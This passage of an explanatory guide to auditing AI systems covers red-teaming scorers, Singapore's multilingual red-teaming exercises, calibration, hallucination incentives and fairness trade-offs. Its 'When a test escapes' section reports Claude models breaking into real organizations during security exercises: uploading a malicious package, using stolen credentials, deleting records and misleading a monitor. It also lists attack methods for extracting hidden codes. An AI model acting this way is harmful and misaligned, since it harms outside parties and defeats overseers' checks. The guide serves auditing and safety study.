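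In *MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of attacks that take several turns of conversation, changing the scorer changed the success rate by about 30% for two of the models. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit that used 6,642 human-verified labels, attributes part of the problem to how developers validate scorers. A scorer may do well on typical responses but fail on text from an unfamiliar model or text that an attack has distorted.

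Scorers can also respond to style rather than content. In *Know Thy Judge* (2025), minor changes that left the harm intact raised one scorer's false negative rate by up to 24 percentage points. Gao added several versions of harmless wording around responses that the scorers had correctly flagged. At least one version changed the verdict in 57% to 100% of cases for the three language models used as scorers, but in only 3.4% for the trained classifier. An attacker who could inspect the classifier's weights still fooled it in 21 of 30 cases. An auditor should therefore treat the scorer as part of the test and measure its errors on a sample of the audited system's own replies.

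### Singapore's tests across languages and cultures

Most tests of bias in language models reflect American or European concerns. In late 2024, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) and the nonprofit Humane Intelligence ran a red teaming exercise for nine Asian countries. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025) describes the design and results.

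The organizers invited 54 people with expertise in fields such as linguistics, sociology and cultural studies. Before the event, they listed the stereotypes that worried them most in their own countries. Gender, geography and social class came up often, but Indian participants also chose caste, and South Koreans chose physical appearance. At the event, the experts tested four models in English and in a regional language, without knowing which model was which. They were to write as ordinary users would and avoid hacking tricks, but this still counts as adversarial testing because they were deliberately looking for failures.

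In one case, a tester asked a model for a conversation between three Singaporean prisoners, convicted of gambling, drunkenness and drug use. The request did not mention ethnicity, but the model gave the men names that matched ethnic stereotypes about each vice. An outsider could easily have missed the stereotypes.

When testers thought they had found bias, they flagged the response, and a trained annotator decided whether to accept it:

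| | Flagged | Accepted | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 829 | 408 | 49.2% |
| Regional languages | 1,380 | 927 | 67.2% |
| Both | 2,209 | 1,335 | 60.4% |

IMDA calls the last column a success rate, but it measures how often annotators agreed with testers. The denominator leaves out every response that nobody flagged, so the rate does not show the share of conversations in which a model showed bias. The figure could be higher for regional languages because the models were more biased in them, because the testers were more fluent, or because different annotators had different standards. IMDA treats the results as indicative for similar reasons.

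Testers needed only one prompt for 86.1% of the accepted cases, but they earned three points for a success with one prompt and only one point for a success with three. One prompt can be enough to produce a biased answer, but the figure doesn't measure how often ordinary users would get one.

Annotation was the hardest part of the project. Annotators had to label each response as either harmful or not, and they sometimes disagreed with testers about whether a statement was a stereotype or a fact. Some prompts had forced the model to choose between two groups, and IMDA suspected that models might pick whichever came first. A tester could check this by reversing the order. A follow-up online exercise with 308 people produced another 3,104 flagged responses, of which annotators accepted 1,887.

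The second exercise, in January 2026, avoided most of the arguments about what counted as a failure. More than 80 testers from 14 countries tried to extract a hidden code from each of seven simulated applications, in English and then in a regional language version or the other way round, and a tester either had the code or didn't. IMDA's *Challenge Report* (2026) sorts the attacks into four categories of its own and calculates success rates from all attempts:

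| How the attack worked | English | Regional languages |
|---|---|---|
| Used gaps in the system's grasp of a language | 48.2% | 58.9% |
| Used unusual spellings, symbols or encodings | 21.6% | 52.5% |
| Appealed to authority or social custom | 37.6% | 26.3% |
| Framed the request as part of another task | 46.3% | 47.3% |

Regional languages were much more vulnerable than English to unusual text but less vulnerable to social appeals. The regional figures are averages across countries, so they can hide a language with especially weak protection. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) describes a tester who needed more than an hour and 58 techniques to get a secret out of an application in English, but got it at once in Khmer with a simple question. The tasks were the same in both languages, so practice on one version may have helped with the other, but even this single case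 is enough to show that the Khmer version was unsafe. If the lender's chatbot passed a test in English, that would be little evidence that it is safe in the other languages its customers use.

### When a test escapes

Adversarial tests can harm people who aren't part of them, particularly when the system being tested can act on its own. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic describes four cases in which its Claude models broke into real organizations' systems during security exercises. The model's task was to retrieve a secret from a fictional target. It was told that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the test environments, which an outside partner built, connected to the internet.

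In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise because its name was similar to the fictional target's, and went on to download user data in bulk and delete records. None of the instructions specified which systems a model was allowed to attack.

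Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed the first three cases in July, after a search of about 141,000 records of test runs. That search missed some runs with internet access. The company found the fourth case while collecting records for METR, an outside evaluator that is now investigating independently. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found no others as serious.

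Anthropic initially considered the cases closer to operational failures because the models kept describing the internet as a simulation. It later concluded that the models had also acted recklessly and had reasoned in a biased way by discounting evidence that their surroundings were real. When researchers made it clearer to Mythos 5 that it was not in a simulation, it continued its attack and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Its explanations also led one of Anthropic's newer monitoring programs to conclude that no real harm was occurring, so a program that reads a model's reasoning needs the same checks as any other scorer.

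Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents. An auditor should have someone test the barrier before the exercise starts, instead of relying on a statement in the instructions that there is no way out. The plan should list the systems that testers and models may attack and name someone who can stop the test. The runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours, long enough for a person or program watching them live to step in. Isolation is not always possible, since some tests need the internet. In a separate case, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took unauthorized actions online (Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026)). Such tests need tighter limits on what the model can do once connected.

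### Is red teaming for show?

Critics sometimes call red teaming theatre. A company can choose friendly testers, give them a few days with the system, then announce that experts have tested it. Brundage and colleagues note that AI developers have substantial influence over the timing, scope and publication of outside assessments that rely on confidential information. Published results are often too vague to check. Kaur reviewed nine public documents from leading AI developers and found only one result that gave the exact numbers of both harmful outcomes and trials.

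Red teams find faults that no benchmark tests for. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions, so it can only reveal the kinds of problems its designers have already thought of. Chouldechova and colleagues are severe critics of success rates, but they still value red teaming as an "existence proof" that a system can fail in a certain way. A benchmark of American stereotypes would not have covered caste, and an English test would not have revealed the Khmer leak. Anthropic's pre-release tests did not reveal misbehaviour as serious as that in the four incidents, partly because Anthropic had never tried an exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was simulated or real.

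This reply is convincing when testers find something, because a failure that others can reproduce is real even if the company chose the testers. It is much less convincing when they find nothing. A company that wants credit for a clean result should publish the threat model, who the testers were, how many attempts they made, how they scored the system's replies, and whether the same testers could break a system with a known weakness. Without those details, an auditor should give the clean result no weight.

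## Measuring whether stated confidence matches accuracy

The remaining test, calibration, checks whether a system's confidence in its outputs reliably indicates how often they will be wrong. If it does, a lender can price loans by risk, and a chatbot's operator can send doubtful answers to an employee before a customer sees them.

### Calibration, accuracy and ranking

A system is calibrated if, among all the cases to which it gives a probability p, the outcome occurs with frequency p. For a system that answers questions, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, write this as

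P(answer is right | confidence = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1.

Of 100 answers given at 80% confidence, about 80 should be right. The auditor needs to know which event a confidence score refers to. The lender's score is a probability of default, so about 12% of borrowers who score 0.12 should default. A chatbot's confidence is usually the probability that its answer is right.

Calibration is separate from accuracy. A system that always states 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, while one that always states 100% confidence and is right 95% of the time is far more accurate but slightly overconfident.

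Calibration is also separate from the ability to rank cases. One in ten of the lender's borrowers defaults, so a model that gave every borrower a 10% risk would be calibrated but useless for telling safe borrowers from risky ones. The software update that halved every score left the ranking intact but made every probability wrong. The usual measure of ranking is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). For answers, it is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. A random ranking scores 0.5 on average and a perfect ranking scores 1.

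### The review step by step

The auditor first collects the production system's scores and the matching outcomes for cases that were not used to train or adjust it. The auditor needs to check the outcome labels here too. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that a valid answer can be marked wrong because the answer key lacks that wording, which makes a model look more overconfident than it is. The auditor also needs a rule for refusals, because dropping them makes a model that refuses the hardest questions look better than one that attempts them.

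Suppose the auditor has 1,000 answers, and the system stated only three levels of confidence:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Share right (95% interval) | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 500 | 400 | 80% (76–83%) | +10 points |
| 70% | 300 | 210 | 70% (65–75%) | 0 |
| 50% | 200 | 120 | 60% (53–67%) | −10 points |

The auditor then draws a reliability diagram, which plots confidence on the horizontal axis and the share of right answers on the vertical axis. A calibrated system's points lie on the diagonal. Here the 90% point lies below the diagonal, which means overconfidence, and the 50% point lies above it. The diagram doesn't show how many cases each point represents, so the auditor should print the counts beside it.

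The expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number. It is the average gap, ignoring its direction, weighted by the number of answers in each band:

ECE = 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.07

Comparing only the averages would make calibration look better than it is. Mean confidence is 76% and accuracy is 73%, a gap of 0.03, because underconfidence on some answers offsets part of the overconfidence on others.

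The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. For these answers it is 0.198, and it splits into three parts:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

0.1980 = 0.0070 − 0.0061 + 0.1971

The calibration error is the weighted average of the squared gaps in the table. Resolution measures how far each band's accuracy is from the overall 73%, so it is higher when a system's stated confidence separates easy questions from hard ones. Uncertainty, 0.73 × 0.27, depends only on the overall share of right answers. The split into these three parts is exact when every answer in a band has the same stated confidence. A system that gave the same answers but stated 73% confidence every time would score 0.1971, slightly better than this one, because this system's calibration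 error is slightly larger than its resolution.

The last step is to check scores near the decision threshold, because a small ECE can hide a large error there. Lowering the lender's threshold from 0.30 to 0.20 would have flagged another 100 borrowers, 15 of whom defaulted. If their scores averaged 0.25, the system predicted 25 defaults. If all other scores were perfectly calibrated, the ECE over all 1,000 borrowers would be only 0.01. Yet the lender would be treating a 15% risk as a 25% risk for the 100 borrowers whose loans depend on where it sets the threshold. Good overall calibration can also hide poor calibration for one demographic group.

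### How bands and small samples distort the result

The ECE depends on how the tester divides the scores into bands. Putting all 1,000 answers above into a single band would reduce it from 0.07 to 0.03. Splitting a band can raise the ECE but never lower it, so a company that wants a low ECE has a reason to use few bands.

Too many bands can make a calibrated system look miscalibrated, because chance alone produces gaps between confidence and accuracy in bands with few answers. Take a perfectly calibrated system whose confidence is spread evenly between 50% and 100%. With 1,000 answers in ten equal bands, its ECE would average about 0.03. With 200 answers in the same bands, it would average about 0.07, the same as for the miscalibrated system in the table.

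A tester can use simulation to estimate how much of a system's ECE is due to chance. A program randomly marks each prediction right or wrong, using the system's stated probability that it is right, and computes the ECE. It repeats this thousands of times. If the system's real ECE is higher than 95% of the simulated ones, chance is a poor explanation.

Auditors can also use measures that don't need bands. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a smoothed version of the calibration error, which doesn't jump when a score crosses the edge of a band, and uses the Brier score as its main measure. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) repeated its analysis with the Brier score and another probability score to make sure its findings did not depend on the ECE. But the Brier score mixes calibration with accuracy. An auditor should fix the bands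 in advance, give each about the same number of cases, and report the gap in each band with its interval as well as any summary.

Published calibration errors are often not comparable. Some benchmarks square the gaps, average them and take the square root, which gives large gaps more weight. The answers in the table would then score 0.084 instead of 0.07.

### Correcting the numbers afterwards

A developer can often improve calibration without retraining the model. Guo and colleagues popularized the best-known method after finding that neural networks had become more accurate but less well calibrated. On one set of images, the average confidence of an old five-layer network closely matched its accuracy, while a newer 110-layer network was more often right but much too confident. This may be partly because a large network that has learned to classify nearly all its training examples correctly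 can still improve its training score by becoming more confident.

Their remedy, temperature scaling, takes the raw scores that the network gives to the possible answers and divides them all by one number, T, before turning them into probabilities:

probability of answer k = e^(z_k/T) ÷ (sum of e^(z_j/T) over all answers j)

Temperature scaling divides a model's raw scores by a number, T, before converting them to probabilities. With raw scores of 3, 1 and 0, the top answer has a probability of 84% at T = 1 and 63% at T = 2. The order of the answers doesn't change, so neither does accuracy. The developer chooses the T whose probabilities best fit the outcomes in a separate set of labelled cases. *On Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction of Deep Classifiers* (2024) describes the method as arguably the most common way to calibrate and says overconfident networks usually need a T above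 1. The temperature setting that controls a language model's randomness uses the same arithmetic, but here T corrects the reported probabilities.

One number cannot repair every pattern of error. Suppose the 1,000 answers above were all answers to yes-or-no questions. An older method, Platt scaling, multiplies the raw score by one number and adds another, so it can also shift every score up or down:

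| Original confidence | Share right | After temperature scaling (T = 1.59) | After Platt scaling (× 0.45, + 0.41) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 70% | 70% | 63% | 69% |
| 50% | 60% | 50% | 60% |

This temperature corrects the top band, makes calibration worse in the middle one, and cannot change the 50% band. Platt scaling nearly corrects all three, but a developer who fits its two parameters to these answers still has to check them on new answers.

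Recalibration can also change decisions. In the lender's toy model, an applicant with z = −1.2 scores 0.23. With T = 2 the score rises to 0.35, and the software flags the applicant instead of passing them. The lender therefore has to reconsider its threshold whenever it recalibrates. The correction also assumes that future cases resemble the ones used to fit it, and it can become less accurate as cases change.

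### Three kinds of confidence in a language model

A tester who can see a language model's token probabilities can use them as a measure of its confidence. This is easy when the answer is a single letter on a multiple-choice test. In free text, the model may split its probability between "Canberra" and "The capital is Canberra," so each wording gets a low probability even though the model gives almost none to any other city. Companies that sell access to their models often withhold token probabilities.

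Another method, which works with any model, is to ask the model how sure it is, though its answer may partly depend on how the question is worded. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models to estimate how likely it was that their guesses about people's lifespans were close. The six ordinary chat models gave round numbers about 91% of the time, compared with about 61% for the five reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering.

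The tester can also ask the same question repeatedly and count how often the answers agree. If eight of ten answers mean the same thing, the confidence is 80%. This takes more computation, and it fails when a model makes the same mistake every time. The result also depends on the temperature setting, since at zero the answers nearly always agree.

No single measure of confidence is best for every model. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites earlier evidence that, in models trained to follow instructions, stated confidence is better calibrated than word probabilities. An auditor should test whichever measure the production system uses. Well-calibrated word probabilities are weak evidence that a chatbot's confidence is accurate when it tells customers it is "95% sure."

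### How later training can damage calibration

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token in a large body of text, which favours calibrated probabilities. If the answer to a certain kind of question is A 60% of the time and B 40%, the model scores best in training by giving A a probability of 60%.

Later training often rewards complete answers instead. Suppose the model earns one point for a right answer and chooses A with probability q. Its expected reward is

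0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2q,

which is highest when q = 1. The model learns to choose A every time, and its word probabilities then suggest certainty about an answer that is wrong 40% of the time.

Experiments have found that further training can damage a model's calibration. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compared three versions of one small model. The original and a version trained to imitate example answers were better calibrated than a version further trained on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Letting models reason step by step also damaged calibration on mathematics questions. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) found that training models to follow instructions made them more overconfident in every language tested, including languages unlikely to appear in the training examples. The two studies'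 findings don't fully match on how much training on example answers harms calibration, so the auditor has to test the particular model.

The damage to calibration is often reversible. In *Know When You're Wrong* (2026), models trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers, had an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.034 after further training on correct examples. The average was 0.135 after more reinforcement learning.

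### Why models guess

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that the way developers score models also encourages false confidence. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know." A model with a 10% chance of being right would therefore average 0.1 points by guessing and none by abstaining. Of the ten popular benchmarks the paper examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining and one gave partial credit. Developers choose training methods and models partly by these scores, so they can end up favoring a model that guesses when unsure over one that abstains.

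They propose telling the model how much a mistake costs. If answering should pay only when confidence exceeds t, a wrong answer must lose t/(1 − t) points. The expected score from answering with a probability p of being right is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. For t = 0.75 the penalty is 3 points. (The 2025 preprint prints 2, a slip that *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) notes.)

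*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), by the same researchers, tested the idea on 4,326 factual questions. Four leading models from late 2025 answered each question twice and abstained if the two answers disagreed. For Google's Gemini 3 Pro, this cut wrong answers from about 28% of questions to 9%, but it also cut right answers from 71% to 61%. A leaderboard that counts only right answers would therefore rank the more cautious version lower. If each wrong answer loses a point, the cautious version ranks higher, averaging 0.52 points per question against 0.43.

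When the instructions set a penalty of 3 or 9 points, all four models abstained more often but still scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering. This weakens the case for changing only the benchmark instructions, though developers could also use such scores in training. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that a moderate reward for saying "I don't know" during training can substantially reduce wrong answers without much loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

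Kalai and colleagues say that a model that doesn't hallucinate should be poorly calibrated, meaning that its probabilities for whole texts should no longer match the text it learned from. The model's stated confidence in its answers can still be accurate.

### What measurements from 2026 show

*AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark from the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, tests models on factual questions and subtracts wrong answers from right ones, with no penalty for declining. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 79% right and a net score of 67, which implies that it answered about 12% of the questions wrong and declined or only partly answered the other 9%. Its hallucination rate, the firm's term for the share of questions not answered correctly that got a wrong answer, is therefore more than half. Two versions of Google's Gemini 4 have the lowest rate, 4%, followed by LFM3-1.7B,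 a very small model, at 8%. The rate means little without accuracy, because a model that answers few questions correctly can still get a low rate by declining nearly all the others.

These figures measure when models abstain. ConfidenceBench, published in July, instead asked 15 models to give a probability with each answer to 200 multiple-choice questions, some of which only someone who had been at a certain place on a certain day could answer. Brier scores, where lower is better, ranged from 0.103 for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview to 0.367 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. One human volunteer, with internet access and a minute per question, scored 0.105.

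ffrench-Constant and colleagues compare the models with a baseline of 0.1875, the score for guessing at random among four options and stating 25%. Five models did worse, but this does not prove that they were badly calibrated. A model that was right on 60% of questions and honestly stated 60% each time would score 0.24. No perfectly calibrated system can be expected to score above 0.25, however, so Flash-Lite's result does show serious miscalibration.

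How overconfident a model looks depends heavily on how hard the questions are. Michael and colleagues tested 11 models, mostly from 2025, on several question sets. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on hard logic problems and underconfident on easier science and reading questions. In the lifespan test, the researchers controlled the difficulty by asking for a guess within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years, and calculated the true chance of success from official life tables. On the hardest version, the models stated 34% confidence when the true chance was under 10%.

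People show the same pattern, and it may arise simply because confidence follows difficulty imperfectly. If an audit mixes easy and hard questions, the errors could cancel out in the average. The test set should match the difficulty of the cases the system handles, and the audit should report results for easy and hard cases separately.

A benchmark's choice of questions can also exaggerate overconfidence. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* kept only questions that several leading models had failed to answer correctly. A similar model would look overconfident on this test even if it were well calibrated, because the selection removed many of the questions it could answer. The encyclopedia entry *Humanity's Last Exam* reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview got 45.9% right in February 2026, with a calibration error of 50 points. It also reports an outside estimate that about 30% of the reference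 answers to the text-only chemistry and biology questions could be incorrect, which would cause some confident right answers to be marked wrong.

A test on research mathematics also found severe overconfidence. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 conjectures in geometry and analysis that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of settling, and to give a probability for each. They removed problems that were unclear or already solved, which left 87. The model's probabilities implied that it would settle about 54 of these, but it settled 9. Its ECE was 0.51, the same as the gap between its average confidence and its success rate, because it was overconfident in every confidence band.

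The model was better at ranking the problems than at assigning them probabilities. Its AUROC was 0.71, and it solved 4 of the 17 problems it rated at 75% or higher, compared with 5 of the other 70. With only nine successes, the 95% interval for the AUROC runs from roughly 0.5 to 0.9, so the evidence is encouraging but weak. The model also chose problems that looked easy, which would make its estimates too high even if it judged conjectures in general without bias. The same would happen at a company that lets an agent choose its own tasks.

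### Long answers and tasks with many steps

A long answer can be partly right, so a single confidence figure for it is ambiguous. Suppose the lender's letter explaining a refusal contains 20 factual claims, each with a 95% chance of being true. The expected share of true claims is 95%, but if errors are independent, the chance that the whole letter is correct is 0.95^20, or about 36%. Before checking a confidence figure, a tester has to decide which of these two it refers to. For a letter that an applicant may use in an appeal, a separate confidence figure for each claim would be more useful than either.

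Multi-step tasks raise a similar problem. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) defines an agent's confidence at each step as the probability that the whole task will succeed, given everything that has happened so far. The paper uses this definition because the final result can usually be checked, whereas there may be many good ways to do a task, so it is often unclear whether a single step was right.

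An auditor cannot work out the probability that a whole task succeeds from confidence in the separate steps, even when each is calibrated. Suppose two agents each carry out ten steps, with a 95% chance of success at each step. If the first agent's errors are independent and any error ruins the task, it will succeed about 60% of the time. If the second agent's steps all succeed or fail together, it will succeed 95% of the time. *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) considers summarizing a task by the last, lowest or average confidence of its steps. All three rules would give 95% for both agents, which is about 35 points too high for the first.

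*Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) instead trains a separate program to estimate a run's probability of success from its full record. This avoids choosing a rule by hand, but it needs many completed runs with known results, which are slow and expensive to collect. A company with only 50 completed runs cannot establish much about calibration by any method. The auditor should also ask what time and computing limits the stated confidence is based on, since an agent may have a 30% chance of finishing in an hour and a 70% chance in a day.

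### When to hand a case to a person

The main practical use of calibrated confidence is deferral, or passing doubtful cases to a person. Guo and colleagues give the example of a medical system that hands a diagnosis to a doctor when its confidence is low.

The right cut-off depends on costs. Suppose a wrong answer costs a company $200 and a human review costs $30. If reviewers are always right, the company should defer whenever

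(1 − p) × $200 > $30,

which is whenever confidence is below 85%. With the 1,000 answers from the worked example, it would send the 70% and 50% answers to reviewers and release the 500 answers at 90%. It would expect 50 errors among those, at a cost of $10,000. There are really 100, costing $20,000, while reviewing all 500 would have cost $15,000. The overconfidence has made the company release answers it should have checked.

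Reviewers make mistakes too. If they got 5% of the answers with 90% confidence wrong, reviewing those answers would cost $20,000, the same as releasing them. The answers with 50% confidence may be hard for people as well. Releasing one of them costs $80 on average, because 40% are wrong. If reviewers get 30% of them wrong, reviewing one costs $90 on average: $30 for the review and $60 for errors. An auditor should therefore measure reviewers' errors on the cases the system defers, since reviewers may make far fewer errors on ordinary cases.

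Ranking answers by how likely they are to be right matters as much as calibration. A system that is right 73% of the time and assigns 73% confidence to every answer is calibrated, but the company can't use those scores to pick out the answers that need review. A useful report would give, for each confidence cut-off, the share of answers the system keeps without review and the error rate among them. At a 90% cut-off, the audited system keeps half its answers and gets 20% of those wrong, compared with 27% of all its answers.

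### Whether people act on stated confidence

Some systems display a confidence figure or add a phrase such as "I'm not sure," then leave the user to decide whether to rely on the answer. Research on whether this works is mixed. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) reports experiments in which such phrases made people more likely to check an answer themselves and less likely to rely on wrong ones. But in a study reported in *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), people accepted hedged responses less often, yet their own answers were no more accurate.

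The two results are compatible, because hedging may make people reject more answers of every kind, right as well as wrong. An auditor who measures only overreliance on wrong answers could miss an increase in how often people reject right ones, so an audit should count both.

Numerical confidence does affect behaviour in some settings. In another experiment in *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration*, people accepted high-confidence recommendations more often than low-confidence ones, but their decisions did not improve because they struggled with the same cases as the AI. A third experiment found that the accuracy people had observed influenced them more than stated confidence did. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied people answering questions with AI help and found that the AI's confidence did not strongly predict whether they switched answers, while the quality of its explanation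 mattered a good deal.

An AI's certainty can have only a small effect on users' confidence. Participants in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) rated their confidence in their own decisions at about 5.9 out of 7 when the AI was highly certain and 5.6 when it was not. Presentation can also make an accurate confidence figure less useful. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) cites experiments with 301 people in which longer explanations increased trust in an AI's answers without helping anyone tell right answers from wrong ones.

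A company that relies on users to notice low confidence should therefore have to show that they do. *Learning to Trust* (2026) randomly assigned people to work with an AI whose confidence signals were normal, too high, too low or reversed (the AI was more often right when it reported low confidence). An auditor could adapt this design by giving the lender's loan officers past applications with accurate confidence scores, distorted scores or none, and comparing their decisions with whether the borrowers later repaid. If officers decide equally well in all three groups, the displayed score is not protecting anyone, even if it is well calibrated.

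## Calibration within groups and its conflict with equal error rates

A score can be calibrated overall and still be wrong for each of two groups. Suppose the lender's system assigns a 20% risk of default to each of 500 men and 500 women, and 130 of the men and 70 of the women default. Overall, 200 of the 1,000 default, as predicted, but the rate is 26% for the men and 14% for the women. An auditor who drew one reliability diagram for everybody would miss this error. If the lender priced loans by score, it would charge the women too much and the men too little.

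A score has calibration within groups if it is calibrated for each group separately:

P(outcome occurs | score = s, group = g) = s, for every score s and every group g.

*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) points out that without calibration within groups, decision-makers have a reason to treat two people with the same score but from different groups differently, because the score means something different for each.

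A score can be calibrated for a group and still serve part of that group badly. Suppose half the borrowers in a district have a 5% risk of default and the other half 35%, and the system gives all of them 20%. The score is calibrated for the district, but a lender that refuses anyone scored above 15% would refuse everyone there, including the half with a 5% risk. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) warn in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* that this can happen without ill intent, if a profit-maximizing program focuses on the groups where there is more to gain.

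### Multicalibration

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues propose a remedy called multicalibration, which requires calibration in every group in a large collection. The groups can overlap and need not involve traits such as race. The collection might contain every group definable by four facts about an applicant, as long as the group is large enough to measure. If four such facts separate the safe half of the district from the risky half, a multicalibrated system can't give both halves 20%.

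To calibrate predictions within groups, a program searches for a group and a range of scores where the predictions are wrong on average and shifts them. It then repeats the search, because correcting one group's predictions can introduce errors in another's. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that the corrected predictions need not be less accurate, measured by squared error, than the original ones.

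With so many groups, some gaps will arise by chance. In the first example, the men's 130 defaults are about 3.4 standard deviations above the predicted 100. But an auditor who checked 1,000 groups would expect roughly one gap that large even if the system were perfectly calibrated.

In *MCGrad*, Tax, Haimovich and colleagues (2025) describe what they believe is the largest use of multicalibration so far, at Meta. Engineers give their program, MCGrad, a list of features such as age and country, rather than a list of groups. The program fits small decision trees to those features and the model's own predictions to find where the predictions are off. It repeats this until another round no longer helps on data held back from training.

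Meta uses MCGrad in hundreds of models, which together make more than a million predictions a second. In live comparisons on 27 models that already used Platt scaling, MCGrad did significantly better on 24. On another 120 models, it reduced the expected calibration error for 86% of them. These production figures measure predictive performance and overall calibration, so they don't show how much particular groups benefited. The evidence on groups comes from 11 public datasets, where MCGrad cut a measure of the worst group's error by 56% on average. When the researchers tested only a short list of groups chosen in advance, MCGrad was the best method on just 5 of the 11 datasets, although two of the competing methods had been given that list.

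Tax and colleagues let MCGrad find the groups because many engineers struggled to define them. An auditor can't leave that to software so easily, since readers of an audit need to know which groups it covered. MCGrad can also make predictions worse after drift, when new cases no longer resemble its training data.

### Why error rates differ when flags are equally reliable

Even a score that is calibrated for every group will usually produce different error rates for them. The reason is easiest to see with yes-or-no flags. Take a group of N people with a base rate of p. If the system finds a share TPR of the true positives (the true positive rate, or 1 minus the false negative rate), it makes N × p × TPR correct flags. Let PPV, the positive predictive value, be the share of all flags that are correct. Then for every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Dividing the wrong flags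 by the N × (1 − p) true negatives gives the false positive rate:

FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × TPR

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, uses this identity to show that if flags are equally reliable in two groups with different base rates, the groups can't have both the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate. Suppose each group has 1,000 people, and the system has a PPV of 0.8 and a TPR of 0.6 in both:

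| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 20% |
|---|---|---|
| True positives found | 300 of 500 | 120 of 200 |
| People flagged | 375 | 150 |
| Wrong flags | 75 | 30 |
| True negatives | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 15% | 3.75% |

An innocent person in the first group is four times as likely to be wrongly flagged as one in the second, even though flags are equally accurate in both groups. To lower the first group's false positive rate to 3.75%, the system would have to find only 15% of that group's actual positives instead of 60%, or its flags in that group would have to be right 94% of the time.

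A score can be calibrated within groups and still have a different PPV in each, because one group may have more people far above the threshold. Kleinberg and colleagues proved a related result about the scores themselves. Three conditions can all hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the system predicts every outcome perfectly: the scores are calibrated within groups, people for whom the outcome occurs have the same average score in both groups, and so do people for whom it doesn't.

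The argument is short. Let y be the average score of people for whom the outcome occurs and x the average score of everyone else, with both the same in each group. In a calibrated group, the scores average p, so

p × y + (1 − p) × x = p, which gives x/(1 − y) = p/(1 − p).

The left side of the second equation is the same for both groups, so the right side must be too, which means the base rates are equal. The only exception is when x = 0 and y = 1, where every prediction is right and the division is undefined.

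Equal base rates make it possible to meet all the conditions but don't guarantee it. One way is to give everyone the same score, which is useless for telling people apart. Kleinberg and colleagues show that the conditions can nearly hold only when the base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. The result also applies to people who estimate risks without software, so replacing the system with a committee would not avoid the conflict.

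### The COMPAS dispute

The conflict became widely known through COMPAS, a score from 1 to 10 that estimates how likely a criminal defendant is to reoffend. Broward County in Florida used it mainly to decide whom to release before trial. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica compared the county's scores from 2013 and 2014 with records of new arrests over the next two years. It treated any score of 5 or more as a prediction that the person would reoffend. The table uses the counts in ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*:

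| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Arrested again (base rate) | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Flags that were correct (PPV) | 63% | 59% |

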